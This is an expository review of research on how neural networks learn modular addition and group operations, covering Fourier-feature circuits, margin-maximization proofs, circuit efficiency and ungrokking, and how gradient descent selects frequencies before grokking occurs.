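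Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. A program that uses a correct explanation can take shortcuts and still prove a high minimum. For 45 of the 100 networks they trained on S₅, the program based on their own explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. A partial explanation can also fail this test, so the result doesn't prove the coset explanation false. Their own explanation also failed for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these deviate from it.

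They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. So even when an intervention has the effect an explanation predicts, it may be weak evidence for that explanation if other mechanisms would respond in the same way.

### What the functional explanation leaves open

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same architecture and different random seeds. All four used the same method, and removing their main frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. But the frequencies were different:

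| Run | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Relabeling the numbers by a constant multiplier can't explain these differences, because the sets have different sizes and no multiplier turns any of the three sets of four into another. The functional explanation applies to all five networks, but it doesn't show why only seed 1 ended up with frequency 2.

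Networks trained on other groups show the same variation. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and found that both the number of representations and the choice among them varied from seed to seed, even with identical training data. Networks learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and at least 100 for the rare one. Among the other representations, too, those with smaller circuits are learned more often. This suggests that training favors small circuits, but the cause could be weight decay, a better chance of finding small circuits from a random start, or something else.

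Researchers can't yet fully explain how many frequencies a network learns. A single frequency is enough to solve the task, but McCracken and colleagues rarely found networks that used only one, and only at the edge of the training settings they tried. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, which maximizes the margin. With a trainable embedding or a second layer, networks learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues discovered this change and write that "we don't know why it occurs".

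## Which solutions the training objective prefers

A network can solve modular addition without Fourier features by storing the whole addition table entry by entry. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Each pair (a, b) has two neurons. One adds the signals for a and b, and the other subtracts them. The network subtracts the second neuron's square from the first's, divides by 4, and adds the result to the score for that pair's correct answer. If both input numbers match the pair, the contribution is (1 + 1)²/4 − (1 − 1)²/4 = 1. If only one matches, it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Every right answer scores 1, every wrong one scores 0, and all frequencies are equally strong in the weights.

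This network is as accurate as one built from Fourier features, so accuracy can't explain why training leads to Fourier features. But the objective also penalizes large weights, and the two networks incur different penalties. An optimality explanation compares how much weight each solution needs to give equally confident answers. It explains more about how a structure arises than a functional explanation does, because training minimizes the objective. It still doesn't explain how training gets from the starting weights to the solution.

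### The normalized margin

A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In a network with squaring neurons, doubling every weight makes every score eight times as large, so scaling up the weights can increase the margin. The normalized margin is the margin after the weights are rescaled to a norm (total size) of 1, which removes this effect.

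Morwani and colleagues measure size by the L2,3 norm. For each neuron, they take the square root of the sum of its squared weights and cube the result. They then add these cubes over all neurons and take the cube root of the total.

Wei and colleagues proved a theorem about networks whose scores grow as a fixed power of the weights, trained with cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize this total loss approaches the largest possible value. The rough reason is that a weak penalty allows large weights, and with large weights almost all the remaining cross-entropy loss comes from the pairs with the smallest margin.

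For the complete addition table, a prime p above 2 and at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, Morwani and colleagues prove that the largest normalized margin is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron has a single frequency k. Its weights for a, b and the answer c are

u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + φ₁)

v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂),

and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

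For p = 113, the formula gives a margin of 0.00023. The memorizing network reaches only 0.00003, even with its weights in the best proportions, so it needs a norm nearly twice as large to match the Fourier network's margin.

### Why one frequency per neuron, and why all of them

The margin is a worst case, so it is awkward to maximize directly. The proof replaces it with an average that is at least as large, because the smallest margin can't exceed the average over all pairs, and the gap to the best wrong answer can't exceed the gap to the average wrong answer. The average is a sum of each neuron's contribution, so we can look for the best single neuron.

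A neuron's contribution to the average is proportional to

Σₖ UₖVₖWₖ cos(φ₁ₖ + φ₂ₖ − φ₃ₖ),

where Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ are the magnitudes of frequency k in its three sets of weights, and φ₁ₖ, φ₂ₖ and φ₃ₖ are the phases. The cosine is largest when the two input phases add up to the output phase. The product of three magnitudes rewards concentration. If a neuron divides its squared weight evenly between two frequencies, each magnitude shrinks to 71% and each product to 35%, so the two products together come to only 71% of what one frequency would give.

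This sets an upper limit on the margin of any network. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that reaches this limit, using eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) neurons in total. The eight neurons for frequency k together compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). When these cosines have equal heights, the right answer scores (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −1/2, for every pair (a, b). The margin is therefore the same for every wrong answer and every pair, so the averages used to derive the limit equal the worst cases.

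By the max-min inequality, the largest worst-case margin a network can achieve is at most the largest average margin, however the pairs are weighted in that average. The two are equal for a given weighting if some network has the largest average margin under it and no other weighting gives that network a smaller average margin. Morwani and colleagues call such a network and weighting a certificate pair. In modular addition, these are the network just described and equal weight on every pair.

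The ties also explain why no frequency can be missing. Any other network that reaches the limit must have the same ties, so for each pair it gives all the wrong answers the same score and the right answer a higher one. This pattern of scores contains every frequency, and each neuron can supply only one.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to sums of k numbers, with neurons that raise their input to the power k. At the optimum, each neuron again has one frequency and the network uses all frequencies, but the width in their proof grows to 2^(2k−2)(p − 1), which is 2,944 neurons for sums of four numbers modulo 47. They trained a network of this size and found the predicted cosine shapes.

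### What gradient descent found at p = 23 and p = 71

Morwani and colleagues trained 500 squaring neurons on the complete table for p = 71, using gradient descent and an L2,3 penalty. The normalized margin rose toward the theoretical maximum over 40,000 steps. Each neuron's input weights ended up with almost all their strength at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) shows the same rise in margin for p = 23.

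They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Each neuron typically had about 90% of its strength at one frequency, and the neurons were again spread nearly evenly over all frequencies. So the result seems to hold approximately beyond the case that was proved.

### When memorizing is cheaper

The theorem assumes training on the complete table. With fewer training pairs, a memorizing network has less to store, so its disadvantage should shrink and eventually reverse. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this idea to explain grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. If we add an example to the training set, a circuit that already predicts it needs no change, but a memorizing circuit needs a larger weight norm to store it.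 Memorizing therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing does not. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

The two networks from Morwani and colleagues give a toy version for p = 113. The Fourier network needs a cubed L2,3 norm of about 4,370 to reach a margin of 1 on its training pairs, and the memorizing network needs about 2.6 for each training pair.

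| Training pairs (toy example) | Price of memorizing | Price of the Fourier network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,300 | 4,370 |
| 1,684 | 4,370 | 4,370 |
| 3,831 (30% of the table) | 9,950 | 4,370 |

The toy critical size is about 1,684 pairs. A stronger penalty would raise both prices by the same factor, so the crossing would stay where it is. (Training could find cheaper networks of either kind, which would move it.)

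Varma and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained on random answers to get networks that only memorize, and on large datasets to get networks that only generalize. They checked that Fourier waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the generalizing networks' scores. Only the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce a given score when trained on more data. But the norms varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

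Varma and colleagues' most informative experiment started with networks that had already learned the whole table and continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As the account predicts, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They call the effect "ungrokking" and also found it on other modular arithmetic and group tasks.

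Ungrokking is hard to explain by usefulness alone. The Fourier circuit already existed and still gave the right answer to every remaining training example, but further training removed it once the network could memorize those examples with smaller weights. This is good evidence that the circuit's survival depends on how large its weights must be compared with those of the alternatives, but weaker evidence about how the circuit first formed.

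Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalize only partly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starts on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six showed this "semi-grokking" at the end of training. Others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before they generalized fully. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through its data. (The toy crossing falls in the same range, but the networks and the penalty are different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.)

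*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks with squaring neurons generalize from a small part of the data if they fit it with a large enough margin relative to their largest single weight. This explains why a solution that needs only small weights to reach a given margin can also have good test accuracy, even though test accuracy has no effect on training.

### Where arguments from the optimum stop

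These results describe the best weights, but a real run may end at different ones. Varma and colleagues found that, on small datasets, networks that started from the weights learned on the full table always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore settled at suboptimal weights. The critical dataset size also depended on the starting weights. Reaching about 70% test accuracy required around 2,000 pairs from a random start, but only 800 to 1,000 when the network had learned the full table first. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an "oversimplified" concept.

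Theory only partly guarantees that training reaches a maximum-margin solution. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) summarizes what is known for networks whose scores grow as a fixed power of the weights: gradient flow increases a normalized margin, and its limit is a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, though it may not be one.

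Such a point need not be the global maximum. Many sets of weights solve the table exactly. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) reports that about 95% of the solutions gradient descent finds can be factored into simple algebraic pieces. The paper attributes this to a strong bias in the optimization and leaves explaining that bias to future work.

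The norm also matters, because a network can have a large margin by one measure of size and a small one by another. For plain gradient descent with a penalty, the penalty determines the norm, but for Adam the norm is less clear. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reports early findings that Adam maximizes the margin relative to the sum of squared weights. According to later work, that result depends on a small constant in the algorithm that hardly matters in practice, and the relevant measure is the largest single weight, at least in simpler models.

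We also can't infer from an optimum how long training takes. In the experiments at p = 71, the gradient shrank so fast as the fit improved that Morwani and colleagues doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. The theorem would hold however many steps the run took. Efficiency alone doesn't delay generalization either. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that differed in efficiency but learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. They leave open why generalizing circuits develop more slowly.

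### All frequencies or only a few?

For p = 113, the margin theorem predicts 56 frequencies, but the transformers that Nanda's group trained used only a handful. Architecture explains at least part of this mismatch. McCracken and colleagues could switch a network from using all the frequencies to using a handful by adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. The network that He and colleagues trained had neither, and its 512 ReLU neurons covered all 11 frequencies at p = 23, even though it was trained with AdamW and without the L2,3 penalty. So neither the optimizer nor the squared activation seems decisive.

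We know from this which change matters, but not why. Under the L2,3 norm, using all frequencies would be better than using a few. Transformers that use only a few either stop short of their optimum or have an optimum different from the one under this norm.

The second possibility deserves attention because of the norm Morwani and colleagues chose. Scores in their network grow as the cube of the weights, and the norm adds up cubes, so doubling the height of a wave doubles its penalty. They chose this match because it lets them combine neurons freely in the proof. He et al. call the penalty non-standard. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, ordinary weight decay gives the same match, since scores and penalty both grow as the square of the weights. But a trainable embedding adds another factor to the scores, which then grow as the cube while the penalty still grows as the square. Doubling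 the height of a wave then increases its penalty by only 59%, which favors a few tall waves over many short ones.

A calculation with waves of equal height at p = 113 shows how much this could matter. Each entry is the margin that a total budget of 1 buys:

| Frequencies | Price proportional to height | Price proportional to height^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
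| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

If the penalty on each frequency grows in proportion to its strength, using all 56 frequencies gives about twice the margin of using the five. If the penalty grows more slowly than strength, the five give a margin 60% larger than all 56, while a single frequency still gives a very small margin.

Varma and colleagues consider circuits that give identical scores on the training data. They prove that ordinary weight decay favors using only the most efficient circuit if scores grow faster than the square of the weights, and using all of them if scores grow more slowly. Frequencies aren't interchangeable like these circuits, because several together separate the answers better than one alone. This would explain a compromise in which the network uses a few frequencies rather than one or all of them.

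This is only a conjecture about the transformers, because the calculation ignores attention and the fact that many neurons share one embedding. An experiment could test it by keeping the embedding trainable but changing the penalty so that it is again proportional to height. If the number of frequencies is limited by the penalty growing more slowly than height, networks should then learn many more of them.

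Explaining how many frequencies a network learns would not explain which ones it learns. On the complete table, relabeling the numbers changes the frequencies but not the margin or the norm. The objective can't favor one relabeled set of frequencies over another, so the choice must come from the starting weights and how training changes them.

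## How gradient descent selects frequencies

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, but after training on modular addition, a typical neuron has almost all its strength at one frequency. Wang and colleagues explain this change by working out the gradient while the weights are still small. They derive Fourier waves from the training data. They object that He and colleagues split the weights into these waves from the outset, and so assume that waves are relevant to addition.

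### What the early gradient depends on

A single neuron has an input weight u(a) for each first number a, an input weight v(b) for each second number b, and an output weight w(c) for each answer c. For the pair (a, b), it computes h = u(a) + v(b), applies the activation function, and adds the result, multiplied by w(c), to the score for each answer c. While the weights are small, all the scores are close to zero and each answer has a probability of about 1/p.

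Near zero, a smooth activation function is approximately c₁h + c₂h²/2. The linear part ought to dominate, because h² is much smaller than h when h is small. On the complete addition table, however, its effect on u(a) cancels. For one pair, the linear part pushes u(a) in proportion to the difference between w(a + b) and the average output weight. As b runs through all p numbers, a + b runs through every answer exactly once, so these differences add up to zero. What remains comes from the squared part:

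du(a)/dt = c · [average over b of v(b)w(a + b) − (average of v)(average of w)] − λu(a),

where c is proportional to c₂. The equations for v and w have the same form.

If this is right, an activation function without a squared term shouldn't work. Wang and colleagues found that linear networks could hardly fit even the training set, and that networks with tanh, which has no squared term, generalized very poorly. Networks with squaring or ReLU neurons generalized well with suitable weight decay. (The expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU, which has a kink at zero.) When He and colleagues swapped the activation function of their trained ReLU network without retraining it, accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or x⁴ but fell to about 4%, or chance level, with x or x³.

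The data enter the equation only by pairing v(b) with w(a + b). Wang and colleagues write this pairing as a table of conditional probabilities, which they call a probability signature. Given the first number a, the table lists how often each second number b occurs together with each answer c. For addition, the entry is 1/p if c = a + b and zero otherwise. The table is therefore 1/p times the matrix that shifts a list cyclically by a places.

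Shifting a wave changes only its phase, which in complex notation means multiplying the wave by a constant. A list that a matrix only multiplies by a constant is an eigenvector of that matrix, so the Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every shift. We can also derive these eigenvectors without starting from waves. Shifting a list by one place p times returns it to its original order, so the constant for a single shift must equal 1 when raised to the power p. There are p such constants, and each belongs to one Fourier wave. Every other shift is a repetition of the single shift, so it shares these eigenvectors.

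### The race between frequencies

If we rewrite u, v and w as sums of waves, the average over b turns into a product of waves with the same frequency. For one nonzero frequency, let U, V and W be the complex numbers that hold its height and phase in the three lists of weights. Then, approximately,

dU/dt = C V̄W − λU

dV/dt = C ŪW − λV

dW/dt = C UV − λW,

where C is a positive constant and the bar reverses the sign of the phase. No other frequency appears in these equations. As long as the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron therefore evolves almost alone.

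Let δ be the misalignment, which is the phase of U plus the phase of V minus the phase of W. The loss gradient changes each height at a rate of C times the product of the other two heights times cos δ. Meanwhile, δ moves toward zero from any start except exactly 180°, which a random start has no chance of hitting. If the phases are already aligned and the three heights have the same value a, all three equations reduce to

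da/dt = Ca² − λa.

One wave comes to dominate because each wave's growth rate is proportional to the square of its height, so a taller wave grows by a larger percentage. If growth were proportional to height, two waves would keep their initial ratio. With C = 1 and no decay, the solution is a(t) = 1/(1/a(0) − t), which becomes infinite at time 1/a(0). A wave that starts at 0.10 becomes infinite at time 10, and one that starts at 0.08 does so at time 12.5.

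| Decay λ | Time | Wave from 0.10 | Wave from 0.08 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 9.5 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 0.09 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 0.09 | 25 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 43 |

(Nothing in a real network becomes infinite. The equation stops applying once the scores are large enough to move the probabilities away from 1/p.)

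With decay, a wave grows only if a is above λ/C. For λ = 0.09, the first wave starts just above this threshold and grows, while the second starts just below it and shrinks toward zero. Decay reduces both waves by the same percentage, so it can't change which one is larger. It delays the first wave's blow-up from time 10 to time 25.6 and removes waves that start below the threshold. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a frequency survives if, without decay, it would have blown up before time 1/λ.

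Throughout training, making the losing wave slightly taller would lower the training loss. The wave still disappears because the loss would fall by less than the weight decay penalty would rise.

A wave that starts taller can blow up later than a shorter one if its phases are misaligned. Suppose there is no decay and the wave that starts at height 0.10 has an initial misalignment of 120°. Its height first shrinks to about 0.095 while the phases turn, and it blows up at time 14.6. An aligned wave that starts at height 0.08 would blow up two units of time earlier.

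### How well the equations predict training

Without weight decay, Wang and colleagues' network only memorized its training pairs, a tenth of which had random answers. They repeated the run with three strengths of weight decay, λ. With λ = 0.0001, the network reached almost 100% accuracy on the correct training pairs, the random ones and the test pairs. With λ = 0.0005, it still generalized but no longer fitted the random answers. With λ = 0.001, training didn't converge.

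These results are consistent with a threshold for survival, and the neurons provide more direct evidence. The weights of most neurons shrank toward zero, while the few neurons that grew had most of their strength at one frequency. Correctly labeled examples drove nearly all of this growth. As the equations predict, neurons with a strong dominant frequency had the same frequency in all three lists of weights, and their phases were aligned.

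The run without decay is harder to explain. According to the race equations, one frequency should win in each neuron even when λ is zero, but this network only memorized. The terms the equations leave out must be responsible, including those from missing and mislabeled pairs.

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues ran the truncated equations and a real network from identical starting weights, using plain gradient descent on the complete table for p = 7. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these the truncated equations gave the same one. The agreement is good, but the test is small. With only three frequencies at p = 7, random guesses would be right a third of the time.

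They also used their method to predict the learned structure for XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 (101 and 011) is 6 (110). If we fix the first number, XOR rearranges the second numbers, just as addition shifts them. For example, XOR with 1 swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. A list that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones only changes sign under this swap, so it is an eigenvector. There are 64 such lists, called the Hadamard basis, that are eigenvectors for every choice of the first number. During training, more and more neurons each concentrated on one of these lists, the same one in all three sets of weights.

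XOR is also a group operation, and general representation theory gives the same 64 lists, so the prediction was correct. But this doesn't show that the method works where group theory doesn't apply. That would require the signatures of a task without group structure to share eigenvectors too.

Another experiment tested the role of the signatures more directly. Early in training, the loss on randomly labeled examples falls faster than the loss on correctly labeled ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to collisions. Random labels sometimes give two pairs with the same first number the same answer, so the two examples reinforce each other, which never happens under addition. They replaced the random labels with a different rule that, like addition, uses every answer once for each first number and once for each second number. Which group's loss fell faster then depended on the share of wrong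 labels, as expected from the collision counts.

### A lottery in each neuron

Earlier in 2026, He and colleagues had described the same competition as a lottery. In their network, the two numbers share one list of input weights, so alignment means that the output phase is twice the input phase. Each frequency's ticket consists of its starting heights and misalignment. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal heights, the one with the smallest starting misalignment wins with high probability.

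Most of the alignment happens while the weights are still small. For a neuron that starts with a single frequency and equal input and output heights, He et al. show that when the output height has grown by a factor of R, the sine of the misalignment has shrunk by a factor of exactly R(2R² − 1). By the time the height has doubled, a misalignment of 90° has fallen to about 4°.

A single neuron that squares u(a) + u(b) computes a + b poorly, because it produces u(a)² and u(b)² along with the useful product 2u(a)u(b). When the phases are aligned, the product raises the score of a + b, but the squares raise the scores of 2a and 2b. Other terms depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel in the sum over neurons if the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle. If all frequencies are also equally represented, the remaining waves add up to a tall spike at a + b and two spikes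 half as tall at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 at p = 23, the network's highest score is at 8, with lower spikes at 6 and 10. He et al. call this pattern a "flawed indicator function".

This division of labor greatly reduces the loss. He et al. constructed networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The loss was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, but 1.64 with only one frequency. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than giving all 23 answers the same probability.

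The phases end up evenly spread because they started that way. The spread greatly benefits the network as a whole, but early training doesn't respond to that benefit. While the weights are small, a neuron's gradient doesn't depend on the other neurons, so it doesn't push the neuron toward a phase that the others lack. He et al. prove that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, if the starting phases are uniformly random, the final input phases are too.

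### From addition to other groups

The shift matrices for addition can all share eigenvectors because the order of two shifts doesn't matter. In many other groups the order does matter, so the corresponding matrices can't all share eigenvectors, and single waves aren't enough to represent the group operation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group by replacing frequencies with irreducible matrix representations, which don't split into smaller ones.

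The main theorem is that, from almost every random start, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, which real-valued weights always include). Within that representation, the neuron's coefficients form a matrix of rank one. A rank-one 3 × 3 matrix is the multiplication table of two lists of three numbers, so six numbers determine all nine entries. The input and output matrices are also aligned, meaning that the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. When the matrices are single numbers, this alignment reduces to the phase rule for addition.

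The proof shows that each neuron climbs an energy function, then classifies every point where the climb could stop. Any such point not in the theorem is either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of starting points. This closes part of the gap left by the margin theorems because it shows where training goes, at least under the simplified early loss.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a test on a group with 21 elements. The group has three irreducible representations that use single numbers and two that use 3 × 3 matrices. After training, each of the 512 neurons had its strength in one representation, its matrices had become almost rank one, and the network got all 441 combinations right.

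For commutative groups, the theory also predicts that the neurons are spread uniformly over all nontrivial representations, but there is no such result for groups in general. The theorem guarantees that each neuron learns one representation, but it doesn't explain why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅ learned some representations more often than others.

### When the data favor some frequencies

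In all the experiments on addition so far, the inputs were one-hot lists, which contain every frequency equally. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analyzed inputs that contain some frequencies more strongly than others. They represented the number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted by a places, and trained the network to output the list shifted by a + b. The data themselves give the stronger frequencies an advantage.

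The method approximates training from very small weights by alternating between two phases. At first, all neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron changes direction to increase its utility, which measures how well its output matches the network's remaining error. Once a neuron's weights grow large enough, it becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further. This changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons start again with a new utility. The loss therefore falls in a series of drops separated by plateaus.

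For modular addition, a neuron's utility is highest when it has a single frequency, the strongest one left in the error. Once a group of neurons has learned this frequency, it disappears from the utility of the others, and the next strongest takes its place. Kunin and colleagues tested this at p = 20 with 18 neurons and a list of three waves, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory gives loss levels of 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0, and the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. The estimated minimum wait for a new frequency scales with the inverse cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the wait eight times as long, other things being equal.

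Kunin and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons move to the strongest frequency from almost any start, but the race equation suggests an exception. Here, C is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so it is eight times as large for the first wave as for the second. A neuron could still settle on the second wave if that wave starts more than eight times as tall as the first. For one-hot inputs, all the coefficients are equal, so the starting weights determine which frequency a neuron settles on.

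### What the accounts share and what they assume

These derivations all show that, for each frequency, the early gradient increases the product of the three heights times the cosine of the misalignment. Morwani et al. maximized the same quantity in their proof about margins. He et al. explain the match by showing that, for small weights, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the average margin. Early gradient descent therefore favors single-frequency neurons for the same reason that they are optimal in the proof.

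The assumptions overlap as well:

| Account | Activation in the proofs | Loss | Data in the proofs | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Smooth, with a squared part | Cross-entropy | Complete table, plus an error estimate for missing and random answers | Small random weights |
| He and colleagues, addition | Squaring | Cross-entropy | Complete table | Small weights, with one frequency per neuron or equal heights |
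| He and colleagues, general groups | Squaring | Cross-entropy | Complete table | Random directions with a small fixed scale |
| Kunin and colleagues | Squaring | Squared error | Complete table | Weights close to zero |

The proofs for general groups also simplify training by splitting it into two stages. The directions of the weights change first, then stay fixed while the neurons' overall scales grow. Ordinary training changes both at once. Kunin and colleagues assume that whole groups of neurons become active together, and their proof that their method converges to gradient flow covers only a much simpler kind of linear network.

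Small weights are one way to make the frequencies independent, and a large number of neurons is another. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* shows that, for squaring neurons and a squared-error loss, the quantities that determine the loss evolve independently as the number of neurons goes to infinity. It also shows that weight decay favors solutions with few neurons. One of its Fourier solutions needs six neurons per frequency, or 336 in total for p = 113, while its memorizing solution needs 12,769.

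### Beyond small weights and complete data

The single-frequency pattern also appears in many networks that violate these assumptions. He et al. found it in networks with ReLU, AdamW and ordinary random initialization. When they started ReLU neurons with a single frequency, small amounts of its multiples appeared during training, such as frequencies 3 and 5 in the input weights of a neuron that started with frequency 1. These amounts fall with the square of the multiple, so the main frequency stays dominant. Squaring neurons, which are easiest to analyze, often trained badly because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grew so fast that they dominated the output and the rest hardly developed.

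But a similar outcome doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Adam rescales each weight's step, so a weight with a small gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. This weakens the feedback that drives the race. In the race equation, smaller starting weights always mean a longer wait, but Wang and colleagues found that under Adam, smaller starting weights could shorten training with suitable decay, so a race under Adam would need its own equations.

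Incomplete data cause a subtler problem, because the linear part of the activation cancels fully only if every second number occurs with every first number. Wang and colleagues estimate that the part left over can be proportional to the size of the weights, while the terms that drive the race are proportional to the square of that size. Smaller weights improve the approximation on the complete table, but on an incomplete one they can make the missing pairs matter more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the predicted and real gradients still had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the researchers don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

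The largest gap in the proofs is depth. They cover only models in which each neuron has its own input weights, so frequencies can compete separately within each neuron. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 512 neurons share one embedding, so a frequency that grows in the embedding becomes available to all of them. This might explain why such networks keep only a few frequencies, since one that grows early could spread to many neurons.

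### Similar features without gradient descent

If the shift matrices come from the data, other learning methods might find Fourier structure as well. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with a Recursive Feature Machine, which has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs under a fixed measure of similarity.
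2. Measure how strongly the predictions depend on each input and each pair of inputs, and collect the results in a feature matrix.
3. Use this matrix to reweight the inputs, then fit the data again.

At p = 61, the training loss was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. During the early rounds, the part of the feature matrix that links the first number to the second was already becoming more regular. Its entries eventually became constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges. Mallinar and colleagues call such matrices circulant, and the Fourier transform breaks them down into separate frequencies. The input weights of neural networks trained on the same tasks had the same striped pattern.

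Symmetry is a reason to expect this. Adding a number s to the first input and subtracting it from the second doesn't change the answer. A method that treats all numbers alike and learns from the complete table must therefore give the pairs (a, b) and (a + s, b − s) the same entry in its feature matrix, which makes the entries constant along diagonals. Mallinar and colleagues trained on only part of the table, where the symmetry is approximate, but the method still recovered the pattern.

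So the waves depend heavily on the data, and much less on gradient descent in particular. But the task doesn't require a learner to concentrate on a few frequencies or to sort them into separate units. Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix, which generally contains all frequencies in random proportions. The kernel machine learned modular addition better than the Recursive Feature Machine, which had to find its own features. In neural networks, the concentration on a few frequencies comes from the way the gradient multiplies the weights of one neuron together, and the starting weights determine which frequency this favors.

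The data allow solutions other than the basic Fourier one. Mallinar and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions reproduce the addition table exactly and differ only on inputs that aren't one-hot lists. Which function a learner finds depends on the learning method.

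## Why generalization can arrive late

Explaining the delay in grokking requires an account of the training dynamics, and researchers have proposed several. A circuit that adds correctly would be as useful at step 100 as at step 10,000, so its usefulness can't explain the delay. The training objective alone can't explain it either, because the formulas for the loss and the weight decay penalty stay the same throughout a run.

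Power and colleagues introduced grokking with a two-layer transformer trained on division. It fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to generalize, and it showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000. Its held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so by that measure it kept getting worse long after it had fitted the training data.

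The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For the group S₅, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the delay five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose almost together.

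### The circuit grows before test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues ran similar ablations on earlier checkpoints of the same network. They measured the loss with only the five main frequencies left in the scores, which shows how well the Fourier circuit works alone. They also measured the training loss with those five frequencies removed. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so this loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorization.

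| Phase | Steps | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network's answers on its training pairs thus came to depend on the Fourier circuit thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped. This jump happened during cleanup, when the sum of squared weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay was removing what remained of the memorized solution.

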